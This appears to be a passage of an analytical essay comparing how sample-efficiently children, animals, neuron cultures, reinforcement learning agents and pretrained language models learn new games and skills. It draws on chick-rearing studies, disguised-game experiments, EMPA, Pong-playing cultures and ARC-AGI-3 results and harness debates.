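The most directly relevant experiments give a network roughly the same early experience as an animal or a child and compare what each learns. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University does this with chicks, because a researcher can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches.

In the basic experiment, each chick spends its first week in a chamber where the only object is a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through a limited range of angles. A chick becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees and tries to stay near it. In the second week, one screen shows the familiar object from an angle the chick has never seen, and another shows a different object. If the chick spends more time near the familiar object, it has recognised that object from the new angle. Wood reported in 2013 that most chicks raised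 with a single object could do this.

Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood then gave the same experience to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. These networks are reputed to need enormous amounts of data, because their design contains few assumptions about images. The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around it, and trained the networks from random weights, without labels, on up to 80,000 of the pictures the chick would have seen. The networks learned to treat pictures close together in time as similar, and came to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. At ten pictures a second, 80,000 pictures amount to about two hours of looking, compared with a full week for a chick.

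This 2023 result is good evidence that neural networks' reputation for needing a lot of data came partly from the kind of data people had used. It covers only one skill, though. The researchers also had to train a small classifier with labels to read out what the networks had learned, which wasn't necessary for the chicks. A chick also has to learn to walk, balance and find the screen in the same week.

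A human child's experience is much harder to match. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) came closest at the time, with 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking life. They trained a network to match single frames with what people were saying at that moment, then tested whether it could pick the frame that fitted a word from four frames of the child's videos. It was correct 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but only 35% of the time on clean pictures of objects it had not seen in the videos. Scientific American suggested that the right type of data could greatly narrow the gap between machine and human learning.

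*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust, Frank and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test, with discouraging results. The researchers trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of head-camera video from 31 children, then tested whether the networks could match nouns, adjectives and whole sentences to pictures, using only words that had occurred in the training data. Both kinds scored close to chance. Networks of the same designs, trained on a similar amount of ordinary captioned photographs, scored close to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from across the web.

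The amount of data was therefore not the main problem. Lin and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how much better the words matched the pictures than shuffled words would. Captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and the children's videos 0.01. A parent may talk about lunch while the child looks at a shoe, yet children somehow learn from this. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that entrants in 2025 had similar trouble combining vision and language in a data-efficient way.

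Raviv and colleagues had more success with sound alone. They trained a network, starting from random weights, on the speech that one child had heard, in the original order. One part of the network learned to divide speech into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit. The network added sequences it could predict reliably to a dictionary of learned items. It learned thousands of words. Its vocabulary grew along much the same curve as the child's, which the parents had reported monthly, but only when the network replayed some speech from earlier days at the end of each simulated day.

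The network had help that the child did not. Raviv and colleagues had software transcribe the recordings and then read the transcripts aloud in a synthetic voice, which removed background noise, echoes and differences between speakers. They also used three settings, including the amount of replay, to account for some children learning faster than others. For the network, learning a word meant recognising a familiar run of sounds, whereas a parent who reports that a child understands "cup" means that the child knows what a cup is.

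Lin and colleagues have made their dataset, 863 hours of video, an open challenge. If a method learns well from it, they would take that as evidence that the obstacle lies in the learning algorithms. Continued failure would be harder to interpret, because the video amounts to about 5% of the hours one child has been awake by age four. It also shows only what children saw and heard, not what they touched or how other people would have responded if the children had acted differently.

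## Experiments that remove or equalise prior knowledge

Nobody can measure exactly how much prior knowledge an adult brings to a new game, but experimenters can disguise the game so that what people know about the world stops helping them. They can also write such knowledge into a program and see how fast it then learns.

### A game with the clues painted over

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues disguised a game they had modelled on Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which DQN scored nothing. A small figure has to climb platforms and ladders, pick up a key and take it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The only reward comes at the door, and the researchers told players nothing except to finish quickly using the arrow keys.

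The researchers then changed how the game looked while keeping its layout and shortest route. For each version they recruited 120 new players online, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another version.

| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
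| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space has textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured empty space, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among many dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the cues about objects masked together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

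The plain blocks hide what each object is. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. When the pictures were misleading, with spikes that looked like ice cream and a door that looked like an enemy, players took almost two minutes longer than with plain blocks.

Even a plain block stands out from the background, so a player can treat it as something worth visiting. Dummy blocks remove this clue. The textured background hides affordances, which are the actions an object allows, such as standing on it or climbing it. Players who find one climbable texture can still look for more of it, unless every ladder looks different.

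Prior knowledge of gravity and the controls mattered less. Players took about three minutes whether the researchers turned the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys.

Dubey and colleagues rank objects as the most important of these cues, then similarity, then meaning and affordances. They note that infants acquire them in roughly that order, from about two months of age to about 18. The ranking is uncertain because the versions that mask objects and similarity also contain an earlier mask. Plain blocks slowed players 2.4-fold, and hiding those blocks among dummies slowed them a further 1.8-fold. Similarly, the textured background slowed players 2.6-fold, and adding mismatched ladders slowed them a further 1.6-fold. By this measure, meaning and affordances matter more than objects and similarity.

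The increase from under two minutes to 20 minutes is the main result, and it is probably an underestimate. So many players gave up on the fully masked game that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and those who quit would presumably have taken longer than those who finished. Many players who finished said they had managed only by memorising the route.

These players still had a lot of prior knowledge. They knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left, that they were playing a game, that games have goals, and that moving up usually means progress. Dubey and colleagues made another version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they themselves struggled to finish after playing hundreds of rounds of an earlier version.

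Masking might also have made the game harder to see, regardless of what players knew. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning agent on games with the same changes. The full game was too hard for their agents, so they used a smaller game and an agent that received extra reward for exploring. The agent needed about four million inputs to solve the original version of this smaller game. Masking meaning, objects or affordances made no significant difference, but masking similarity nearly doubled the number. They put this down to the agent's convolutional network, which is built to treat things that look similar alike. The control is reasonably convincing, although they averaged only over runs that succeeded.

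In the same smaller game, people needed about 3,000 inputs, at about 50 a second, while the agent needed four million, or about 1,300 times as many. If masking all the object cues slowed people 11-fold there too, the agent would still need about 120 times as many inputs as people. This estimate is rough because it combines two games, but it suggests that knowledge of how things look accounts for only part of the gap. The rest could come from the knowledge players kept or from a better way of learning.

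Prior knowledge can also reduce the reward a player collects. In a small game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Writing the knowledge into a program

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) instead built human-like assumptions into a program, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA).

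EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their types and positions, instead of pixels. It is also given in advance which object it controls and which ones are walls. It assumes that objects of one type all behave alike, that they may move by themselves, chase or flee, and that they affect each other only by touching. A contact can have 14 kinds of effect, such as destroying an object or picking it up. A game ends when the number of objects of some type reaches zero.

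What EMPA has to learn is which rules apply in the game at hand. It compares possible sets of rules by Bayes' theorem,

P(rules | observations) ∝ P(observations | rules) × P(rules),

and starts by treating all of them as equally likely. A game with ten types of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, so picking out the right one takes about 125 bits. That is very little for a game. Because EMPA assumes that the same contact always has the same effect, a single collision usually settles the rule for that pair of types. If a rule later fails, EMPA looks for a condition, for example that a door opens only for a player with a key.

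This determines what EMPA explores. It plans routes to contacts it has not yet observed, and tries those contacts again after it picks up a new item. Suppose the screen shows three yellow squares and a red one. EMPA goes to the nearest yellow square, which vanishes on contact. It now has a rule for yellow squares and can test whether removing all of them wins the game.

To plan, EMPA uses its best set of rules as a simulator and searches through imagined moves. It gives credit for winning, for partial progress such as leaving one fewer yellow square, and for getting closer to the next one. A long search covers up to 1,000 imagined situations, and EMPA doubles the limit if it finds no plan. It plans again whenever it ends up somewhere unexpected or a nearby dangerous object moves in a way it did not predict.

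Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 simple games, made up of 27 basic games and their variants. Each had four to six levels. They also had 300 people play six games each, so 20 people played every game. Everybody saw plain coloured squares, with the colours shuffled between players, which removes meaning in much the same way as Dubey and colleagues' blocks did. They scored learning by

efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken).

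A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and ahead of people on about two thirds. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, as fast as the median person. Double DQN won the first level as quickly as people, but took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had won no others after a million steps.

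Those two agents could not have matched people's speed. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, while Rainbow was set to store 20,000 steps before it started learning. Tsividis and colleagues say that neither agent was designed to learn so fast, and that they included both to show how much human-like knowledge might help.

### Whether built-in knowledge explains the gap

EMPA is good evidence that a few general assumptions about objects, contact and goals are enough to learn these games at human speed. It is weaker evidence that people learn quickly for the same reason. Comparing it with Double DQN does not isolate the effect of prior knowledge, because EMPA also receives objects instead of images and has a planner that could compute for up to 24 hours per game.

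The researchers' own tests suggest that EMPA's planner and exploration matter a lot. When they kept its way of learning rules but replaced its purposeful exploration with partly random moves, it failed on many games, about as many as Double DQN did. Removing the credit for partial progress also led to failures. So the knowledge saved samples mainly because EMPA used it to decide what to try next.

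The larger objection is that EMPA's rules come from the language in which all 90 games were written. EMPA uses only part of that language, but its set of possible descriptions nearly always included the correct description of a game, or something close to it, which isn't guaranteed for a person. On Chollet's account, this would be a clear case of a developer supplying skill by hand-coding knowledge, and the engineers' understanding of the games partly replaced the samples that EMPA saves. Tsividis and colleagues accept that they don't know whether the approach would work in worlds that fit its assumptions less well.

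I think the objection is right about EMPA as a general learner but mostly irrelevant to the comparison with people, whose assumptions also came from elsewhere. EMPA doesn't show how a machine could get such assumptions without a person writing them down. Pretraining is one way, and pretrained models have since come close to the human pattern on similar games.

### Neurons that play Pong

A third design avoids the question of an animal's past by using neurons grown outside an animal. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew brain cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip full of electrodes, and connected the chip to a simplified game of Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was. Software moved the paddle up or down depending on which of two groups of regions on the chip was more active.

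After a hit, the cells received a short, regular burst of pulses. After a miss, they received four seconds of pulses at random times and places. The researchers were testing the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act to make their input less surprising. If the theory is correct, the cells should change their activity in ways that avoid misses.

"Learning" here meant that the average rally was longer in minutes 6 to 20 of a session than in the first five minutes. Cultures of both kinds improved. Chips without cells, a paddle driven by random noise, and cultures that received no information about the ball did not. Cultures that received no feedback after a miss did not improve significantly either. But the human cells started out worse than the controls, so part of their gain was just catching up. Performance late in a session did not rise significantly over three days of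 testing, so the cells may have adjusted to the stimulation each time without keeping much of what they gained.

Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compared such cultures with DQN and two other standard agents, A2C and PPO. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each agent got 70. The match is therefore in rallies, which the researchers then converted to minutes. The cultures ended with longer rallies than any of the agents, and only the cultures' rallies grew significantly longer. Training the agents for tens of thousands of rallies took them past the cultures. (In an earlier version of the work, Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, reported steady improvement over 11,000.)

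The comparison is less even than the 70 rallies make it seem. Twenty minutes is under a fifth of the play that Atari 100k allows, and the three agents were not designed to learn from so little play. Khajehnejad and colleagues left more sample-efficient methods for later work. The agents also started from random weights, while the 24 cultures averaged about 11 sessions of play each.

The agents' input also put them at a disadvantage. The researchers worried that a full image might slow learning, so they also tried two simpler inputs. One contained only the changes in the ball's and paddle's coordinates between frames, which show which way the ball is moving but not where it is. The other gave the ball's position without the paddle's, whereas the cultures received the ball's position relative to their paddle. The agents did worse with these simpler inputs, as one would expect if the inputs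 left out information the agents needed.

Most of the public criticism was about terminology. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), written by thirty scientists, disputed that the cells had shown intelligent or sentient behaviour. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023), the team replied that it had used "sentience" in a defined technical sense, and agreed that the field needs shared definitions. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2022 called the behaviour simple circuit responses. That seems fair, and it doesn't conflict with the measured improvement.

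The pulses after a hit and after a miss differed in voltage, frequency and duration as well as predictability, so the cells may have responded to one of the first three instead. Several of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, which develops the system.

Even a flawless result would be hard to apply to animals. Growing separated cells on a chip removes the brain's genetically specified layers and long-range connections, along with inherited rewards, the senses and all earlier experience. The neurons keep only their ability to change their connections. The experimenters then added a different kind of prior when they chose which electrodes stood for which positions and which regions moved the paddle. A culture is therefore not equivalent to an animal without prior knowledge or to a network with random weights.

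It can also be unclear which part of such a system is learning. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes how 200,000 neurons on a Cortical Labs chip clumsily played the shooting game in early 2026. Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the software, warned that the decoder, the program that turns firing into moves, "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to play the game with little help from the cells. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Cole included switches that let others test whether the cells matter.

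### The same tests for both sides

Experimenters can also give biological and artificial learners the same preparation and the same tests. *On sample efficiency in artificial and biological agents*, Prinster's (2019) master's thesis at MIT, set out to measure the raw difference in sample efficiency this way. Prinster designed a set of tasks that each call on a different aspect of general intelligence. Both kinds of learner go through an initial learning stage, meant to control for prior knowledge, and are compared only on how fast and how well they learn afterwards.

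A shared warm-up introduces both learners to the controls and the setting before the test. It cannot prepare them equally, because they learn different things from it. Harlow's monkeys needed thousands of trials to learn a rule for choosing between two objects, while an adult human would probably apply that rule from the first problem. If the warm-up were long enough to bring a network up to the adult's level, the experiment would mostly measure how long the warm-up has to be.

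The Animal-AI environment, which Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Marta Halina introduced in 2019, equalises the tests by giving agents tasks that copy laboratory experiments on animals. The agent looks for food in a simulated arena. In some tests it has to take a detour around a transparent barrier, and in others it has to remember food that has rolled out of sight. Developers could train their agents in the arena but did not see the tests beforehand.

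In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave some of these tests to 52 children aged six to ten, and compared their results with those of 30 agents from a competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did much better at detours, at finding hidden food and at working out where food must be by ruling out other places. Both groups did badly when they had to use a tool.

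The children had years of experience with real walls and real food, while the agents had experience only of the arena, so this compares abilities more than learning speed. The comparison with animals is even less direct, because their results come from the original laboratory experiments, not the arena. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues put language models that could process images into the same arena without further training. The models solved some of the tests, but children did better. Those models are two years old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

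### What each design can hold equal

Disguising a game gives a lower limit on how much prior knowledge helps, because players always keep some of it. Building prior knowledge into a learning algorithm shows that a particular set of assumptions is enough for fast learning, but not that people use those assumptions or that an algorithm needs all of them. Neither kind of experiment measures how much of the gap in sample counts is due to prior knowledge.

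| Design | Held equal | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised game (Dubey and colleagues) | The rules, and most cues from how things look | Knowledge of physics, controls and games |
| EMPA (Tsividis and colleagues) | The games, and pictures without meaning | Form of input, knowledge of how the games are written, time to compute |
| Cultures against agents (Khajehnejad and colleagues) | The number of rallies in a session | Input, feedback and earlier sessions |
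| Shared warm-up (Prinster) | Preparation just before the test | Everything learned before the warm-up |
| Animal-AI | The tests | Earlier life, and practice in the arena |

The chick experiments come closest to equalising experience, because the researchers controlled everything the animals saw from hatching. But no experiment can start an animal from random weights, because even a newly hatched chick has a brain shaped by its genome.

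## What pretraining supplies to AI agents

Harlow's monkeys could solve a new problem after one trial because they had already worked through hundreds of similar ones. A pretrained agent has comparable prior experience. Its developer first trains a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, usually with code and images mixed in, and then often trains it further on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. By the time the model meets an unfamiliar game, it has processed descriptions of many games, and of keys, doors, enemies and scores, whereas DQN started its first game with less prior knowledge than any newborn animal.

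A language model isn't exactly like an experienced animal, because it learns mostly from records that people have left rather than by acting and seeing what happens. Its past training is also harder to check. Harlow could list every trial the monkeys had taken, but developers rarely publish what they trained a model on, so outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar a supposedly new game is to it.

### Sharing out earlier experience

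The estimate that divided a 20-year-old's waking hours among the skills that draw on them generalises to a simple formula:

samples per skill = new samples + shared samples ÷ number of skills that use them

New samples are the experience a learner needs specifically for one skill, while shared samples are experience that helps with many skills, such as a childhood or a pretraining run.

Take the 16-year-old who learns to drive with 20 hours of practice after about 90,000 waking hours. If 1,000 skills of similar size draw on those hours, driving costs

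20 + 90,000 ÷ 1,000 = 110 hours.

If only 100 skills do, it costs 920 hours.

A language model's experience is most naturally counted in tokens. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 20 trillion tokens, and the model then needs 100,000 tokens of play to work out a new game. If 1,000 skills share the pretraining, each skill's share is about 20 billion tokens, and the 100,000 tokens of play add almost nothing to that. The most avid reader in Frank's estimates had encountered 400 million words by the age of 20, or 400,000 words for each of 1,000 skills. For the model's share per skill to fall to 400,000 tokens, 50 million skills would have to draw on its pretraining.

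That is less absurd than it sounds, because a developer can copy a model and nobody can copy a 20-year-old. If a million copies each work out 50 unfamiliar tasks, the pretraining has served 50 million. A thousand teenagers who learn to drive need a thousand childhoods. (Two copies that work out the same game have learned one skill or two, depending on the question. Someone who wants the work done would count two, and someone who wants to know the range of the model's abilities would count one.)

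The formula gives an average, so it doesn't show that pretraining helps with some skills much more than others. Its two terms also affect each other, since a learner with more useful shared experience usually needs fewer new samples.

### Learning in the input and learning in the weights

In-weights learning is one of two ways a pretrained model can use new samples. The developer adjusts the weights on the new examples in many small steps, as in DQN's training or in pretraining itself. The changes last, so the developer can discard the examples afterwards.

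In-context learning does not change a model's weights. Suppose a model is playing a game in which orange squares vanish on contact. The harness, the software around the model, records every observation and action and gives the model the whole record at each turn. At turn 12 the player touches an orange square, and the square is missing from the next observation. At turn 40 the record still includes turn 12, so the model can use what happened then to choose its action. One example may be enough, because the model only has to pick the right rule from many it can already express. If the harness deletes turn 12 from the record, the model loses that information.

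After long practice on slot-machine problems, Duan and colleagues' network learned new ones in a similar way, by changing its internal state while its weights stayed fixed. Pretraining seems to produce the same ability for a much wider range of tasks.

### Discovering the rules of a game

*Reason to Play* is the clearest comparison of people, pretrained models and agents that learn from scratch. Its grid games are written in the same description language as the 90 games Tsividis and colleagues used to test EMPA, their program with built-in assumptions about objects and goals. Thirty-two adults each played six games while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Each game had nine levels, and players spent 60 seconds on each, whether or not they won. They saw only coloured squares, so they had to find out what each colour did.

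The researchers gave the same games to eight reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Five were versions of Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion to 397 billion parameters, and three came from DeepSeek. Each model received a text list of colours and positions instead of a picture, along with a record of everything so far, including its own earlier reasoning. The model moved on to the next level after winning twice in a row. The researchers also ran Double DQN, EMPA, and EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned model of the game.

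Their main measure was discovery time, the number of steps before a player's first win on a level. They compared sets of discovery times using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average shift, on a logarithmic scale, that would turn one set into the other. If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 0.28 corresponds to a typical factor of 1.3 in the number of steps, and 3.07 to a factor of about 21.

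| Player | Distance from human discovery times | Median steps per repeat win | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 | 75% |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 | 11% to 65% |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 | 64% |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 189 | 28% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 40 | – |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was closest to people, and seven of the eight reasoning models were closer than EMPA. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings for Double DQN on each game, so careless tuning doesn't explain its poor result. EfficientZero V2's distance from people includes the steps it took in a warm-up course, which it needed before its first win.

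The distance makes some of the reasoning models look better than they are because it leaves out levels a player never wins, which have no discovery time. The smallest Qwen model won only 12 of 108 levels, yet its discovery times were closer to the human ones than EMPA's were. DeepSeek V4-Flash had the least human-like times of the eight but the second-highest solve rate, 59%. When these models win, they need about as many steps as people do, but people win more levels. The models came close to human ability on some games, such as Bait and Zelda, and fell far short on Lemmings, where the player has to guide other characters.

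The models also gained less than people did from a first win. After winning a level once, a player knows the rules and only has to make the moves, and people then needed a median of 32 steps for each further win. The smaller Qwen models tended to replay their first winning route move for move, including the detours. If a model had gone to the door, then to the key and back to the door in its first win, it did the same in its second, even when its own reasoning had mentioned going straight to the key. This is a natural weakness for a learner whose memory is a written record, because it can copy the winning sequence from the record. The tendency was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

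The models had some help from their instructions, which included a general description of grid games and hints about how to discover rules, and from the text list, which meant they didn't have to pick out objects in a picture. Tom Schaul published the games' description language in 2013, so their training data probably included it too. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot control for what the models learned earlier.

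The brain recordings hint at what pretraining supplies. The researchers gave each model the game states that players had seen and used its internal activity to predict the players' brain activity at the same moments. In the visual areas, predictions from the best models correlated with the recordings at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reinforcement learning agent stayed below 0.015. A reasoning model with random weights did about as badly as the reinforcement learning agents. Cutting the history given to the trained model to a tenth of its length made almost no difference. The similarity to people therefore lies in how a trained model represents the current scene, and these results are not evidence about how it learns during a game.

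### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a first attempt

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a harder and more tightly controlled test, a set of 135 games that its designers wrote for it. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can use up to five keys, an undo key and clicks on single cells. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so the player can rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, some things pursue goals, and shapes can be symmetrical. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

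The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. They judged two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They aimed for levels that random play would win at most once in 10,000 attempts, but accepted more luck on the easy opening levels. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones are harder and deliberately unlike them.

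The score measures action efficiency. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

so an agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%, and one that takes twice as many as the baseline gets 25%. A cap stops an agent from gaining much by beating the baseline. (The published formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, while the accompanying text caps the score itself at 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, suppose an agent matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and 1.25 times as many on level 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

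(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 22.8%.

The software stops an agent once it uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least 4%. A total score below 4% therefore means that the agent left some levels unfinished.

For the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game for the first time at a test centre in San Francisco. The designers kept a game if at least two of the ten completed it. On every level, they ranked the people who finished by their number of actions and used roughly the middle one as the baseline, for example the third of five. This is stricter than the average person's performance because it leaves out people who got stuck. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark, announced that humans score 100%, by which it meant that people can solve every game. A typical tester would score much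 less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the public games that the average tester scored 48%.

### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the best AI models scored less than 1%. The evidence that scores have risen since then comes mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated table that appears to list each model's best score with any harness.

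| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The jump in September came from GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it on the 55 private games that the foundation uses for commercial models. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own interface, which keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter, since a model that beat the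 median that often could hardly have scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra kept track of a game by writing its mechanics as logical rules and inventing a compact shorthand for the current state and its plans. In one game, its notes recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts. These rules and notes serve as a world model. DreamerV3 has to fit its world model to many thousands of steps, whereas Astra built one from a few observations, using concepts it already had.

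In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to Faisal's (2026) account of ARC Prize's year-end results in *ARC Prize 2026*. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee such scores. The same table includes Grok 4.7 (September) at 10.05%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) at 5.81%, and Inkling 2 Small (November) at 2.55%. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, which consists of static puzzles. So skill at inferring a rule from given examples doesn't automatically carry over to games where the player has to find the examples.

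### What the action count leaves out

On this test, only moves that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning, calls to software tools and retries inside the model are not counted. Computation can evidently replace a good deal of experience here. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at the medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. The maximum setting also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves and so processed the record fewer times.

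Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison, as with replay. These games also pause until the player acts, but driving in traffic or keeping a robot balanced doesn't allow such pauses. An agent that learns from few actions by thinking for a long time after each one would lose much of its advantage in those tasks.

Human testers may use more actions than they need, because a key press takes a fraction of a second and trying something is often easier than thinking it through. A model has to process its full record for each move. Part of Astra's lead over the median person may reflect this difference in the work each action takes, rather than in how much each learns from an observation.

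Harnesses also affect the scores, and some harness changes are easy to justify. OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in July and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could look back at about 42 frames, while a single late level can take 50 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. A person who forgot all their thoughts after each key press would also do badly, so the harness with memory seems more natural for a comparison with people.

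The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but noted that different settings for different companies create a parity problem.

A harness that people write for particular games can contain the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had tuned on a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. In the extreme, a program that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on all the public games without learning anything.

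Training on similar tasks is the hardest of these problems to rule out. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the model used the right colours for the numbers in a grid in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The foundation took this as a sign that the training data contained many such puzzles. A developer could also have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on them. For interactive games, a developer could train the model on thousands of invented games in the same format, roughly as Harlow trained the monkeys on many problems of the same kind.

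If a developer did this, each private game would still have its own rules and goals, and an agent that worked them out in fewer actions than people would still be learning quickly from new samples. But the practice games would count as shared samples, and the result would be weaker evidence about how the agent handles other kinds of tasks. Human testers have also played games before, though presumably far fewer and in other formats.

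In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called the system impressive and welcomed its use of symbolic world models, but considered it unknown how robust that ability is. He expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world and the best results where answers are easy to verify. The ARC-AGI-3 games are among the easier tasks, because their rules don't change within a game and completing a level confirms that the player had the right goal. OpenAI considers the benchmark saturated (*GPT-6 Astra*), so further evidence on how robust the ability is will have to come from other tests.

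### The price of one more skill

The essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website that compared teenage drivers with self-driving cars also contains Patel's objection to explaining the gap by prior knowledge. An educated adult and a pretrained model both bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new task, and the model's shared samples are far more numerous. If shared experience explained the difference between people and networks, a pretrained model should learn another skill from about as few examples as the adult. Patel argues that developers instead need far more examples for each skill they add than an educated person would. His objection concerns the new samples in the formula, so spreading the pretraining over more skills does not answer it.

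*ARC-AGI-3* supports this, arguing that reasoning models automate work only where the underlying model already covers the domain and an exact check can tell the model whether an answer is right. Assembling the data and building the checks is expensive. A person's ability to reason, by contrast, doesn't depend on such coverage.

Pretrained agents can learn some skills entirely in context. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, they learn from a few dozen or a few hundred moves, and the strongest models now need fewer moves than people do. The system need not be especially large or expensive. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested its ideas about a game in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected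 ideas and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without changing its weights in response to the test games. Frieder did prepare it for this competition, including with reinforcement learning on earlier runs in one of the submissions, so its shared samples include practice close to the test.

An agent keeps what it learns in context only as long as the record lasts, and the record has to fit into the model's input. The model also has to process the record again at every move, and a second copy of the model that meets the same game has to start over unless somebody gives it the record.

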